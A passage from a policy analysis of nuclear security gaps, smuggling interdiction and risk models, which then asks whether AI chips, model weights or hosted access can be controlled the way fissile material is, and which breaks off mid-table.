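Stolen material can stay missing because no institution has the job of looking for it. Guards are usually responsible only for what is inside the fence, and customs officers work at the border. Between the two, police will search only if someone tells them what to look for.

Suppose staff at a storage site discover on Monday that someone has just taken a can of HEU. They spend two days recounting, and the ministry takes three more to decide whether to tell neighbouring countries, so the warning arrives on Saturday. A thief who needs one day to reach the border has crossed it by Tuesday. Each office may have followed its own rules, and the border post may have a working detector, but without the warning its officers have no reason to treat Tuesday's alarm differently from the ones that tiles and cat litter set off. As in the earlier example of screening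 at ports, a correct tip-off would have made the alarm far more credible.

A reviewer can look for gaps between institutions by asking who is responsible for each activity, what they must report, who checks, and who acts when something is missing.

| Activity | Responsible | Must report | Outside check | Acts on a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on civil material | The government | Quantities, to the IAEA | IAEA inspectors | IAEA board, then the Security Council |
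| Guarding civil material | The government and the operator | Its laws, if it has joined the Convention | None, unless the government invites one | National police |
| Guarding military material | The armed forces or weapons agency | Almost nothing abroad | None | The same government |
| Border controls under Resolution 1540 | Every government | Mostly voluntary plans and reports | None | National police and customs |
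| Tracing seized material | The country that seized it | Thefts, to the countries concerned | None | The country that lost it |

Only safeguards have an answer in every column, and even their last answer is weak. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of Iranian HEU for a year, and the agency has no power to search for the material.

### Military material

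About 1,240 of the world's 1,810 tonnes of weapons-usable material, almost 70 percent, is in weapons or available for them. The Convention on physical protection does not cover this material, and the agencies that hold it answer only to their own governments.

Some governments check themselves fairly well. The American inspector general's reports on Y-12, for example, were public and critical. But a bomb made from one country's material could explode in another, and most foreign governments have no way to judge the risk.

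For about two decades, the United States could partially check nuclear security in Russia because it was helping to fund it. When it paid for a fence or a vault door, it generally wanted its specialists to see the finished work, so they visited sites that no treaty would have opened to them. The original Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. In December 2014, Russian officials told the United States that Russia would no longer accept its help at most of these sites and would pay for security itself.

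Russia could probably afford the guards by then, so the end of the visits may have mattered more than the end of the funding. Outsiders now have little evidence on whether Russia has maintained the equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the two biggest reasons for the fall in Russia's 2026 score were the suspension of cooperation and Russia's production of more weapons-usable material.

### Resolution 1540

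On paper, Security Council Resolution 1540 fills many of these gaps. It binds every member of the United Nations, including those that never joined the Convention, and it covers military as well as civil material. But it requires "appropriate effective" security and border controls without defining what that means. It also calls for each government to write a plan for carrying it out, but this is voluntary and some have not done so.

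The committee that oversees the resolution can respond to requests for technical help, but according to the National Academies, it has no authority to confirm that a country complies. A government could therefore pass a suitable law, train nobody to enforce it, and still appear in the committee's records as having made progress. If a serious failure came to light, the Security Council would have to decide what to do. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the recognised nuclear-weapon states and hold most of the material.

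One argument for a committee without powers of inspection is that many developing countries lack the money and staff to control their borders, and they may be more open with a body that offers help than with one that could accuse them. But this does not explain why the committee has no programme to guide countries on stopping nuclear shipments.

It also has not worked with the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, on preventing nuclear smuggling. The IMO's port security code covers ships, terminals and their staff, but not the cargo. The National Academies want the IMO to add guidance on scanning cargo before loading, which would give ports a common but voluntary standard. The US Coast Guard programme that checks whether foreign ports follow the code has never had enough money to inspect individual ports regularly, so the new guidance would probably go largely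 unchecked too.

### When someone finds material

A seizure of weapons-usable material shows that at least one site failed to protect it. The country that makes the seizure needs to secure the material, warn others, find out where it came from and help stop further losses. Under the Convention, a member that learns of a theft must tell the countries that appear to be affected as soon as possible, and inform the IAEA where appropriate. But no member has to share information if its national law protects that information or if sharing it would endanger the member's security.

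Nuclear forensics is the laboratory work that links material to its source. Scientists measure the mix of isotopes, which depends on the reactor or enrichment process that produced the material. Impurities may point to a particular plant, and the packaging may carry ordinary evidence such as fingerprints.

Radioactive decay also works as a clock. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. If the plant removed all the americium when it last purified the plutonium, and ignoring the americium's own much slower decay, the age is:

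**years since purification ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)**

Equal numbers of americium and plutonium-241 atoms mean that the plutonium was last purified about 14 years ago, and three americium atoms for every atom of plutonium-241 mean about 29 years ago. Investigators can then rule out plants that were not purifying plutonium at that time. The result also gives the earliest possible date of the theft, which could have happened at any time since.

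To identify the site the material came from, the laboratory usually needs a sample or production record for comparison, and often only the suspected source country has one. Governments keep such data secret because the data could reveal something about their weapons. A government that has lost material has another reason to stay silent, since confirming a match would be embarrassing and might lead to demands for access to the site. Russia's denial that the Munich plutonium was Russian may be an example.

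Laboratories can still compare one seizure with another, which helped investigators link the three lots of HEU seized in Georgia. These comparisons help police look for the rest of the stock. They are less help in stopping a leak, because someone must first establish which site the material came from.

The country that finds the material may also hold back information. Police may need the sample as evidence, and intelligence services want to protect informants. Reports to the IAEA's trafficking database sometimes arrive years late, when they can no longer help catch an accomplice.

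Each country could reduce the conflict by keeping a private catalogue of its own material. A government that seized material could send its measurements to that country and ask whether they match, without seeing the catalogue. This protects the secrets, but it depends on an honest answer from a government that may have reason to lie.

### The loss of regular contact

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, led jointly by the United States and Russia, let officials practise together before they had to handle a real case. Its workshops and exercises covered detection, forensics and emergency response. The initiative had grown to 89 member countries when it paused after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

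The United States and Romania then set up a successor, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 63 of the countries in its index as members, not including Russia, China or India.

The Initiative mattered because it kept officials in different countries in contact, and an official who finds smuggled uranium may need to call a counterpart in the country it came from. It never carried out inspections, so its pause removed no formal check. The new forum preserves contacts among its members, but not with Russia, the likely source of much of the material seized so far.

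Other meetings have also faltered. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) describes how governments created a contact group of senior officials to continue the work of the four Nuclear Security Summits, but the group became dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the IAEA's 2024 nuclear security conference, governments failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration, though more than 70 countries supported a statement by the conference's co-presidents.

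In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of all its members, agreed on none of its five customary resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). These resolutions set priorities for the agency's staff, including on safeguards and nuclear security. Inspections do not depend on them, but the failure suggests that agreeing on anything more demanding would be hard.

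### No lead agency in the United States

The United States has far more money and expertise than most countries, but it has a similar problem. The National Academies found in 2024 that no department or agency had overall responsibility for detecting and intercepting nuclear material. Funding was also uneven across programmes. The Obama administration spent two years on a joint strategy for supply-chain security, but the result, published in 2012, set only general goals and changed none of the programmes.

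The scheme for certifying trusted shippers shows what can happen when responsibilities are unclear. It has more than 11,000 member companies, which account for over half of American imports by value. Customs and Border Protection encourages them to follow good security practices but lacks the staff to audit them regularly, so it cannot easily tell which of the companies it trusts are careless.

A lead agency could decide who warns whom after a theft, test the arrangement in exercises, and tell Congress when cuts in one department leave another without support, all without running every programme itself. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office did some of this work, but it could not give orders to other departments. The need for coordination has probably grown since Congress broke up the office's successor in April 2026. But another reorganisation would have drawbacks, because the last merger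 drove out many of the specialists.

### The IAEA's shortage of money

In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid their contributions for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

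The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the agency's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the annual budget, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). That is about €200 million, so late payment by these two countries alone can leave the agency short of cash. Members have little reason to pay on time, because they lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind.

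The agency kept working through August, and its inspectors were measuring Syria's uranium in early September, but the financial crisis had not ended. Members have also held the regular budget at the same nominal amount, so it buys less as prices rise. The IAEA expects total resources of €759 million in 2026, with more than 40 percent coming from outside the regular budget, much of it from voluntary contributions.

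Nuclear security work depends heavily on voluntary contributions. These can fund programmes that the regular budget would not cover, but donors can choose which projects to support and stop paying when their priorities change. A long shortage could hurt training courses and advisory visits first, because they are easier to postpone than inspections that the agency is legally required to carry out.

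### Why governments resist outside checks

Governments have good reasons to keep some facts secret. An attacker would benefit from knowing how many guards are on duty, where the cameras are or what the design basis threat assumes. Data on military material may also reveal something about a country's weapons. Many governments also argue that guarding dangerous material is a sovereign duty, since foreign reviewers would not face the consequences if their advice were wrong.

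Neakrase notes a different complaint from some countries with little or no nuclear material, which see nuclear security as an imposition or a barrier to peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Their complaint is easier to understand when the countries asking for stricter rules exempt their own military stocks.

These arguments justify keeping details secret, but not withholding everything from other countries. A government can publish its laws and say how often it tests its guards without revealing who won the last exercise. But such statements give limited reassurance, as the contractors' assurances about Y-12 showed.

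Peer review can reveal problems that published laws don't, such as a broken camera. At a government's invitation, the IAEA sends a team of foreign specialists to study the country's rules, visit sites and write a confidential report. But governments choose whether to invite reviewers and which sites to show them, so those with the most to hide can avoid the process. NTI's *restore forward progress on nuclear security*, from the 2023 index, records that 11 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material had become less willing to give such international assurances. Only Belarus and Britain improved, both by hosting peer reviews.

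### What the 2027 conference could change

During the summit years, NTI called for a shared global system because no common international standards existed and no body had a mandate for oversight. The amended Convention has since given its members common principles, but it has no inspectors.

Binding standards with outside verification would address the problem most directly, since voluntary reviews may miss the worst sites. But governments were slow to ratify the last amendment, so binding standards would be hard to obtain. Governments negotiating a new amendment might also settle for a standard so low that every site already met it.

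Neakrase proposes more modest changes for the Convention's 2027 review conference. A further conference now takes place only if a majority of members ask for one. Neakrase wants regular conferences, each setting the date of the next, and better use of Article 14, under which members report the laws that put the Convention into effect. Agreement on these changes seems possible, since the 2022 conference reached consensus only weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

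Under a separate convention, countries with nuclear power plants regularly submit safety reports for other members to question. A similar arrangement for security would have to leave out sensitive details, but it would make governments explain long delays and missing rules to their peers.

If some members block consensus, others can go ahead without them. At the 2014 summit, 35 countries promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations and host periodic peer reviews. The 2027 conference could encourage more countries to join them and ask those already taking part when they last hosted a review. Military stocks would still be outside the Convention, so only the governments that hold them could give assurances about them.

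## Dividing effort between the source and interdiction

A government with more money for nuclear security could buy better vaults, train police to investigate smuggling, or install radiation detectors. Vaults are part of source security, which means accounting for, guarding and removing material at the sites that lawfully hold it. Police work and detectors are part of interdiction, which means finding material after a theft.

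Matthew Bunn argues that securing nuclear material at its source has the greatest leverage. In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), Michael Levi argues that many imperfect defences can work well together, because a plot has to succeed at every step. Both would secure the material first, and they disagree mainly about how much the later defences add.

### The case for the source

Guards know where their material is, but people searching for stolen material have to look almost everywhere. Bunn compares border detection to a football team defending its own goal line, except that the line is thousands of kilometres long and partly unguarded.

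The risk of theft is also concentrated at the weakest sites, so Bunn thinks modest spending on a few of them could greatly reduce the global risk.

### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates that risk numerically, starting with the number of groups that want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Each group has a yearly chance of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or nuclear material by one of four routes. If the attempt succeeds, the group must still produce a working bomb and deliver it.

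In Bunn's example, two groups each have a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Help from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

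The products add up to 0.20, the chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or enough material. Bunn assumes a 40 percent chance that the group then produces a working bomb and a 70 percent chance that it delivers and detonates it:

**0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056**

Each attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in an attack. At 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is about 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, including some of the wider economic damage, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

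Nearly all of these inputs are judgements. Bunn knew of three to six attempts in the previous 15 years. If there were no others, each group's yearly chance of making an attempt would be between 10 and 20 percent. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts, and thought 40 percent possible. Raising this input alone from 10 to 40 percent increases the ten-year risk from 11 to 37 percent. Bunn also conceded that his estimate of a 20 percent chance of a successful purchase may seem too high, since none of the known smuggling cases appears to have involved a real buyer.

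A post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called the calculation "detailed, plausible" but noted that Bunn does not regard the model as definitive. Bunn notes that the choice of model structure usually matters far more than the input values, but he did not try to measure how much uncertainty it adds.

The model is more useful for comparing policies, and Bunn used it to test two. In the first, better security at the source cuts the success rate of thefts by half and of black-market purchases by 40 percent. It also discourages groups, which make 20 percent fewer attempts. The ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 percent. Without the drop in attempts, it would fall only to 17 percent.

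In the second, counterterrorism eliminates a fifth of the groups and reduces the others' chance of success by 40 percent. Bunn's article gives the resulting risk as 9.4 percent, but the calculation starts from the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent risk per attempt. The correct result is about 15 percent, so the two policies do almost equally well. Together they would reduce the risk to about 7 percent.

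Bunn chose the size of each improvement as an illustration, so the model cannot show where a dollar buys more safety. It also has no separate term for border detection. It does show how many plots depend on theft. In Bunn's example, the two kinds of theft and black-market sales account for 95 percent of successful acquisitions. Most black-market sales also begin with a theft, so better source security works against all three routes.

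### The case for many imperfect layers

Levi imagines a plot with ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is about 35 percent. If defenders double the risk of failure at each step, from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of completing all ten drops to about 11 percent, even though each defence stops only one attempt in five.

People tend to dismiss each weak defence separately. Levi compares this to the mistake of judging lottery tickets one at a time. Any one ticket will almost certainly lose, but somebody who holds half the tickets has an even chance of winning.

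Terrorists also make mistakes and have bad luck. In 1995 a group planning to blow up airliners over the Pacific started a fire while preparing explosives, which exposed the plot. Before the millennium celebrations, an officer at the Canadian border noticed a nervous driver and found explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. Levi wants defences that can exploit such accidents, even if nobody can predict them.

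Avoiding one defence usually makes a plot more likely to fail in another way. A group that recruits no skilled engineers, for fear that police will notice, is less likely to build a working bomb. If the terrorists in the ten-step plot halved the risk of failure at every step, their overall chance of success would rise from 35 to 60 percent. But if each change also doubled the risk at another step, their chance would return to 35 percent.

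Even imperfect border controls might discourage a cautious terrorist group. Potter's *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, reports American estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had only a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. A group with enough material for only one bomb might not accept those odds, though the comparison with drug smuggling is loose.

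Levi's percentages are as invented as Bunn's, and Mueller used the same method to get odds of one in a million. Levi accepts that such calculations are often meaningless for a whole defence and prefers to look for ways one measure strengthens another. The argument that defenders need to succeed only once is also about a single plot. If ten separate plots each had an 11 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 68 percent. Ten serious attempts are unlikely because material is scarce, which is another reason to keep it scarce.

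Potter thinks Levi's approach makes sense but finds it underdeveloped. Levi wants governments to prepare for realistic threats as well as the worst case, but does not define those threats or describe the full defensive system. He also overlooks one of the most promising measures at the source, ending civilian use of highly enriched uranium (HEU).

### Where they agree

Levi calls state stockpiles the "gateways to nuclear terrorism", and his first recommendation is to secure them better, though he doubts that this can ever be enough. Nuclear material is harder to secure than the gold at Fort Knox, the American bullion store, although people often compare the two tasks. The amount of gold at Fort Knox is known and the gold hardly ever moves, while nuclear material travels often and some countries have never made a full physical inventory of theirs.

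Besides securing material at its source, Bunn's 2006 article recommends police stings, rewards and anonymous tip lines, and trained police units in every country that smugglers might cross. He also supports detectors at important crossings, though he expects less from them. The National Academies put the layers in the same order in 2024, calling denial of access the key to prevention and describing detection as the second line of defence.

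### Multiplying the layers

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 20 percent of attempts to steal enough material succeed. Police miss 70 percent of the successful thieves, and the border misses 80 percent of those who remain:

**0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112**

About 11 in every 100 attempts get through. Halving any one of the three figures halves that total, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to prefer the source. The choice depends on how hard each halving would be. Guards at the source already stop 80 percent of thefts and would have to stop 90 percent, while border officers catch 20 percent of smugglers and would have to catch 60 percent.

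The border figure also depends on where smugglers go. Suppose 60 percent of them avoid the screened crossings, and detectors catch half of the others. The border then misses:

**0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8**

If better detectors catch 90 percent of the smugglers who pass them, 64 percent of all smugglers still get across the border. The total falls by only one-fifth, from 0.112 to 0.0896. If every smuggler avoids the screened crossings, the total is 0.14 no matter how good the detectors are.

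Patrols between the crossings could do about as well as the better detectors. If patrols caught one in four of the smugglers who avoid the screened crossings, the total would be 0.091. This supports the Energy Department's recent preference for equipping police and patrols.

### What breaks the multiplication

Simple multiplication assumes that improving one layer leaves the others unchanged. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends modelling dependencies between layers explicitly, partly because an opponent may respond to a stronger defence.

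Better detectors, for example, may lead more smugglers to avoid them. If the share who do so rises from 60 to 78 percent, the better detectors bring no benefit. But longer or riskier journeys may also make smugglers easier for police to catch, as Levi would expect. If all the smugglers take such journeys and police catch 44 percent of them, up from 30 percent, the total is again 0.112, even though the detectors catch nobody.

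Thieves can adapt as well. If a government improves security at 19 of its 20 sites, they may choose the last one. Bunn warns that they may also recruit more people or buy better weapons, which could make adequate protection expensive. Work at the source still has one advantage over guarding a long land border, because a government can list its sites and eliminate the weakest by removing their material.

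Corruption can defeat several layers at once. Bunn's 2009 article describes a colonel in the force that guards Russia's nuclear sites who was reportedly arrested in 2008 for soliciting bribes to overlook security violations. The security chief at Seversk, a large Russian plutonium and HEU plant, had called its guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries". Thieves can also coerce honest staff. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland got around a two-person rule by kidnapping the families of two bank managers and forcing the managers to use their keys together to open the vault.

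Some material may also have left its site before the guards improved. The table applies both problems to the invented example.

| Assumption | Chance of getting through | If thefts succeed half as often | If the border misses half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layers are independent | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| One attempt in ten uses material already stolen | 0.157 | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| One attempt in ten has corrupt help that defeats every layer | 0.201 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

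Better guards cannot protect material that has already been stolen, so old thefts strengthen the case for police and border work. When corrupt help reaches every layer, improving any one layer achieves less. Halving either the thefts or the misses at the border then lowers the total by only a quarter, and vetting staff or ensuring that no official has influence over several layers may be more useful.

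In 2006 Bunn thought already-stolen material was probably a small part of the problem, partly because no known seizure seemed to involve material stolen long before it was seized. That reason is weaker now, because the HEU seized in Georgia between 2003 and 2010 had probably been missing since the 1990s.

Dependence can also help the defenders. Suppose a site notices a theft at once and warns everyone. If the police then miss 50 percent of thieves and the border misses 60 percent, the total falls to 0.06, which is nearly as good as halving the number of successful thefts, even though the guards have stopped no additional thieves. An accurate daily inventory and a fast warning therefore deserve high priority, because they make later layers work better.

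### When the owner refuses help

A government that wants to pay for nuclear security may be denied access to the site where its spending would help most. Russia, for example, has refused most American help since the end of 2014. Pakistan had accepted advice and some equipment by 2009, according to Bunn, but it did not let American specialists visit its nuclear sites or know where they were. It feared that the United States might try to seize its weapons, and suspected that donated equipment might contain listening devices.

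A foreign government therefore cannot simply move money from detectors to the most worrying vaults. It can pay to convert or shut down research reactors whose owners agree, and help police in countries near the sites closed to it. Police work may be the best use of the next dollar in those regions, even if Bunn is right that better guarding would achieve more.

Owners may also spend too little on their own sites. A theft in one country could lead to an attack in another, so better guards partly benefit other countries. Bunn adds that a country may see little point in improving its security if thieves can still steal material elsewhere. Diplomatic pressure might then improve security more than money would.

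### What the published budgets show

For fiscal year 2007, the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office counted 74 American programmes that contributed to nuclear detection, with a combined budget of about $2.8 billion. GAO gives this division:

| Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|
| Combating nuclear smuggling abroad | $1.1 billion |
| Detection at the US border | $220 million |
| Security and detection inside the United States | $900 million |
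| Support for several layers | About $575 million |

The border itself received only about 8 percent. But these figures don't cleanly separate source security from interdiction, because Shea lists Cooperative Threat Reduction, which also secured and dismantled weapons, among the programmes in the detection system. Where detection was only part of a programme's work, officials counted a share of its budget, and that share may have been wrong. Officials at three departments told GAO that they used the budget data mainly as a status report on individual programmes.

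Newer figures cover separate activities and different years.

| Activity | Published US spending | Problem with comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| Converting reactors and removing material | $496 million in 2024 | Includes disposal in the United States |
| Detecting smuggling abroad | $181 million in 2026 | Leaves out what partner countries pay |
| Imaging at US borders | More than $2 billion since 2019 | Mainly meant to catch drugs |
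| Intelligence and police work | No usable total | Much is secret or covers all kinds of crime |

The largest omission is what owners spend on guarding their own material. Foreign assistance budgets do not include it, and many governments keep the details secret. *Nuclear Security Spending* found that the United States spent at least $52.4 billion on nuclear weapons and related programmes in 2008, but that figure excludes classified programmes. The public therefore cannot see how much goes to intelligence, the layer that has probably contributed to many of the seizures.

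Even complete budgets would show only what each layer costs, and to compare their value a government also needs to know how much risk each one removes. The Department of Homeland Security has a model of nuclear terrorism risk, but according to the National Academies it leaves out insiders at nuclear facilities because other agencies deal with them. The government therefore cannot use the model to fully compare a new detector with better protection against insider theft, the most common kind of nuclear theft. The National Academies also found that other agencies either did not know about the model or dismissed it.

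In their separate study of nuclear terrorism, the National Academies asked the White House to review counterterrorism budgets across the government because they feared that competition with other great powers would draw money away from this work. Such a review would be more useful if it covered interdiction and the guarding of material together.

### Costs to trade and the total bill

Guarding a vault delays almost no cargo, though stopping a plant to measure its material can be expensive. Detection at ports puts some of its cost on shippers, so government budgets understate the total. In the earlier example, checking innocent alarms with handheld instruments delays trucks by a total of about 33,000 hours a year. If a truck and driver cost $100 an hour, that adds up to about $3 million a year, a small sum for a large country. Scanning all ten million containers at $15 each would cost about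 $150 million, and in Wein's cargo model, achieving a high chance of finding a weapon would cost billions.

John Mueller argues that the risk is exaggerated, which leads to a more basic objection, that the whole effort may cost more than it is worth. His article *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a long history of "dramatic risk inflation". In 1946 Oppenheimer warned that three or four men with a smuggled bomb could blow up New York. Mueller replies that the blast from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy about 1 percent of the city's area, though fires and fallout might spread the damage.

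Spending passes a simple test of value if:

**yearly cost < reduction in yearly risk × cost of an attack**

If an attack would cost $4 trillion, as Bunn estimates, the $2.8 billion detection budget pays for itself if the programmes reduce the yearly risk by 0.07 percentage points, or prevent one attack about every 1,400 years. Whether they achieve that depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

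| Yearly risk without the programmes | Share of the risk they must remove |
|---|---|
| 3.4 percent (Bunn's example) | 2 percent |
| 0.34 percent (ten times lower) | 21 percent |
| 0.1 percent (about 1 percent per decade) | 70 percent |
| One in a million | Impossible, since the expected loss is only $4 million a year |

Bunn argues persuasively that even a risk far below 29 percent would justify substantial spending. But if the risk is 1 percent per decade, programmes that most smugglers can avoid might well not be worth their cost. The $4 trillion figure is also uncertain, and halving it would double the share of the risk that the programmes must remove to break even. A literature review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) cites a study in which the highest estimate justified five times as much defensive spending as the lowest.

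Mueller's objection applies most strongly to expensive equipment with no other use. Levi recommends measures that also work against other kinds of terrorism, so good police and intelligence work can pay for itself even if no nuclear plot ever occurs. Removing unneeded material saves the cost of guarding it. If a reactor's HEU costs $2 million a year to guard properly and $20 million to replace and remove, the savings cover the cost in ten years, however small the risk of nuclear terrorism.

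## Choosing what to control in AI: chips, model weights or access

Governments trying to prevent nuclear terrorism concentrate on controlling fissile material because every nuclear explosive needs it and copies of a weapon design can spread unnoticed. Some people who fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid want to take the same approach to AI. This approach can work only if something in AI is as controllable as plutonium.

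### What there is to control

A modern AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set them by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

Training and running a model both take processing power (compute), which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training one of the best models can use tens of thousands of chips for months, while running a finished model takes far fewer.

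A company can let others use its model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can refuse a request, check a customer's identity or close an account. The company can instead release an open-weight model, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines as one whose weights other people can download, run and adapt. The company then cannot see what those people do with the model or stop them.

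A government could try to control AI chips, model weights or access to hosted models. An AI access control restricts who can use a capable AI system or what it will do for them.

### How each compares with nuclear material

Nuclear material is controllable because it is scarce, countable, hard to copy, at least somewhat detectable, and necessary for every nuclear explosive.

| Property | Weapons-usable material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Hosted access |
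|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes, for now | Only until someone releases them | Yes, for the best models |
| Countable | Yes, with measurement errors | Yes, as separate items | No, once copies leave the developer | Yes, by the provider |
| Hard to copy | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, because users can train other models on the answers |
| Detectable | Weakly and at short range | Not at a border, but large data centres are hard to hide | No | Only by the provider |
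| Needed for every attack | Yes, for a nuclear explosion | No | No | No |

Of the three, chips are the most like nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made reasonably advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated production of the newest. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium in solution, because they can be counted rather than measured.

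Unlike nuclear material, chips emit no signal that a border detector could pick up. Ansari counts this as a limit of the nuclear analogy, but it may matter less than it seems, because most of the known seizures of HEU and plutonium came from police work rather than border detectors. Investigators can catch chip smugglers too. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. At tens of thousands of dollars each, that is several thousand chips, so the case is also evidence that restricted chips are getting past the export controls.

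Model weights are more like a weapon design than like plutonium because they can be copied. The Khan network's electronic files reportedly turned up in several cities, and destroying one set left the others intact. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which may make a theft easier to detect, but detecting it would not recover the copies.

A group cannot cause a nuclear explosion without HEU or plutonium. Nothing in AI has this last property in the table, of being indispensable to an attack. Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in the 1990s without AI. A capable model might let less skilled people attempt something similar, so withholding it could prevent some attacks, but a group without it still has other ways to learn.

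### A proposal to control all three

The fullest plan for treating AI like nuclear material is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The plan is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, and it has three parts.

Compute security would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, mostly by applying nuclear accounting methods to them. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip and its recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would verify that old chips were scrapped, not secretly resold. Chips could also report their location and shut down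 if someone took them to a forbidden country.

Information security would protect the weights from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who believe AI should be free to all, but not a superpower's intelligence services. They argue that keeping out those services could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also want governments to agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody could reverse the release.

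AI security covers access to models that developers host. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help, such as virologists. Governments would test these safeguards, and a developer whose model helped cause a disaster would be presumed partly liable.

The plan depends on cooperation between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has its own reasons to keep chips from terrorists, and they cite the Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia as a precedent. The programme is a fair precedent for cooperation when interests coincide, but most of its work ended when relations collapsed in 2014.

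They also rely on a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes models more capable, but it does not show that a particular capability will always need the same amount of compute. Controlling chips could keep that capability from terrorists for good only if it did.

### How ready the hardware controls are

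Ansari reviewed 20 ways to control AI through hardware and rated how close each is to working. Export controls, data centre inspections and the usage records of cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are available now. Power meters can reveal a large computing centre, but they can't show whether it is training AI or forecasting the weather.

Location checks could follow fairly soon. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Setting up and maintaining such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to one estimate.

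Meters that count a chip's calculations and switches that disable a chip if it lacks a valid licence are among the tools that an international treaty would need most, but they still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for chips that contain them to become common. If work began in 2026, these chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chipmaking may have spread to more countries, and developers may have learned to train advanced models on scattered computers. Ansari expects that the opportunity to impose such controls could end between about 2032 and 2036.

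Even if cloud companies measured computing use accurately, a developer could stay under a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among them. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations, which its developers could in theory have split into 58 runs of 10²². Leonid Smirnov hid his thefts of highly enriched uranium at Podolsk in much the same way, by keeping each one within the losses his institute tolerated. Cloud companies could detect split runs if they pooled their records, but that would expose customer information.

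Ansari thinks chips may not need to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. That standard suits a treaty between governments, which fear exposure, but it would be less effective against a terrorist group, which might not care if someone found the evidence after an attack.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, raises a more basic objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill large numbers of people, but doubts that anyone can restrict access for long, because the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it.

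Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually, anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical model that costs $100 million to train, and to the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235.

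| Years later | Cost of training an equally capable model | Uranium-235 for a bomb, if it fell as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 25 kg |
| 1 | $17 million | 4.2 kg |
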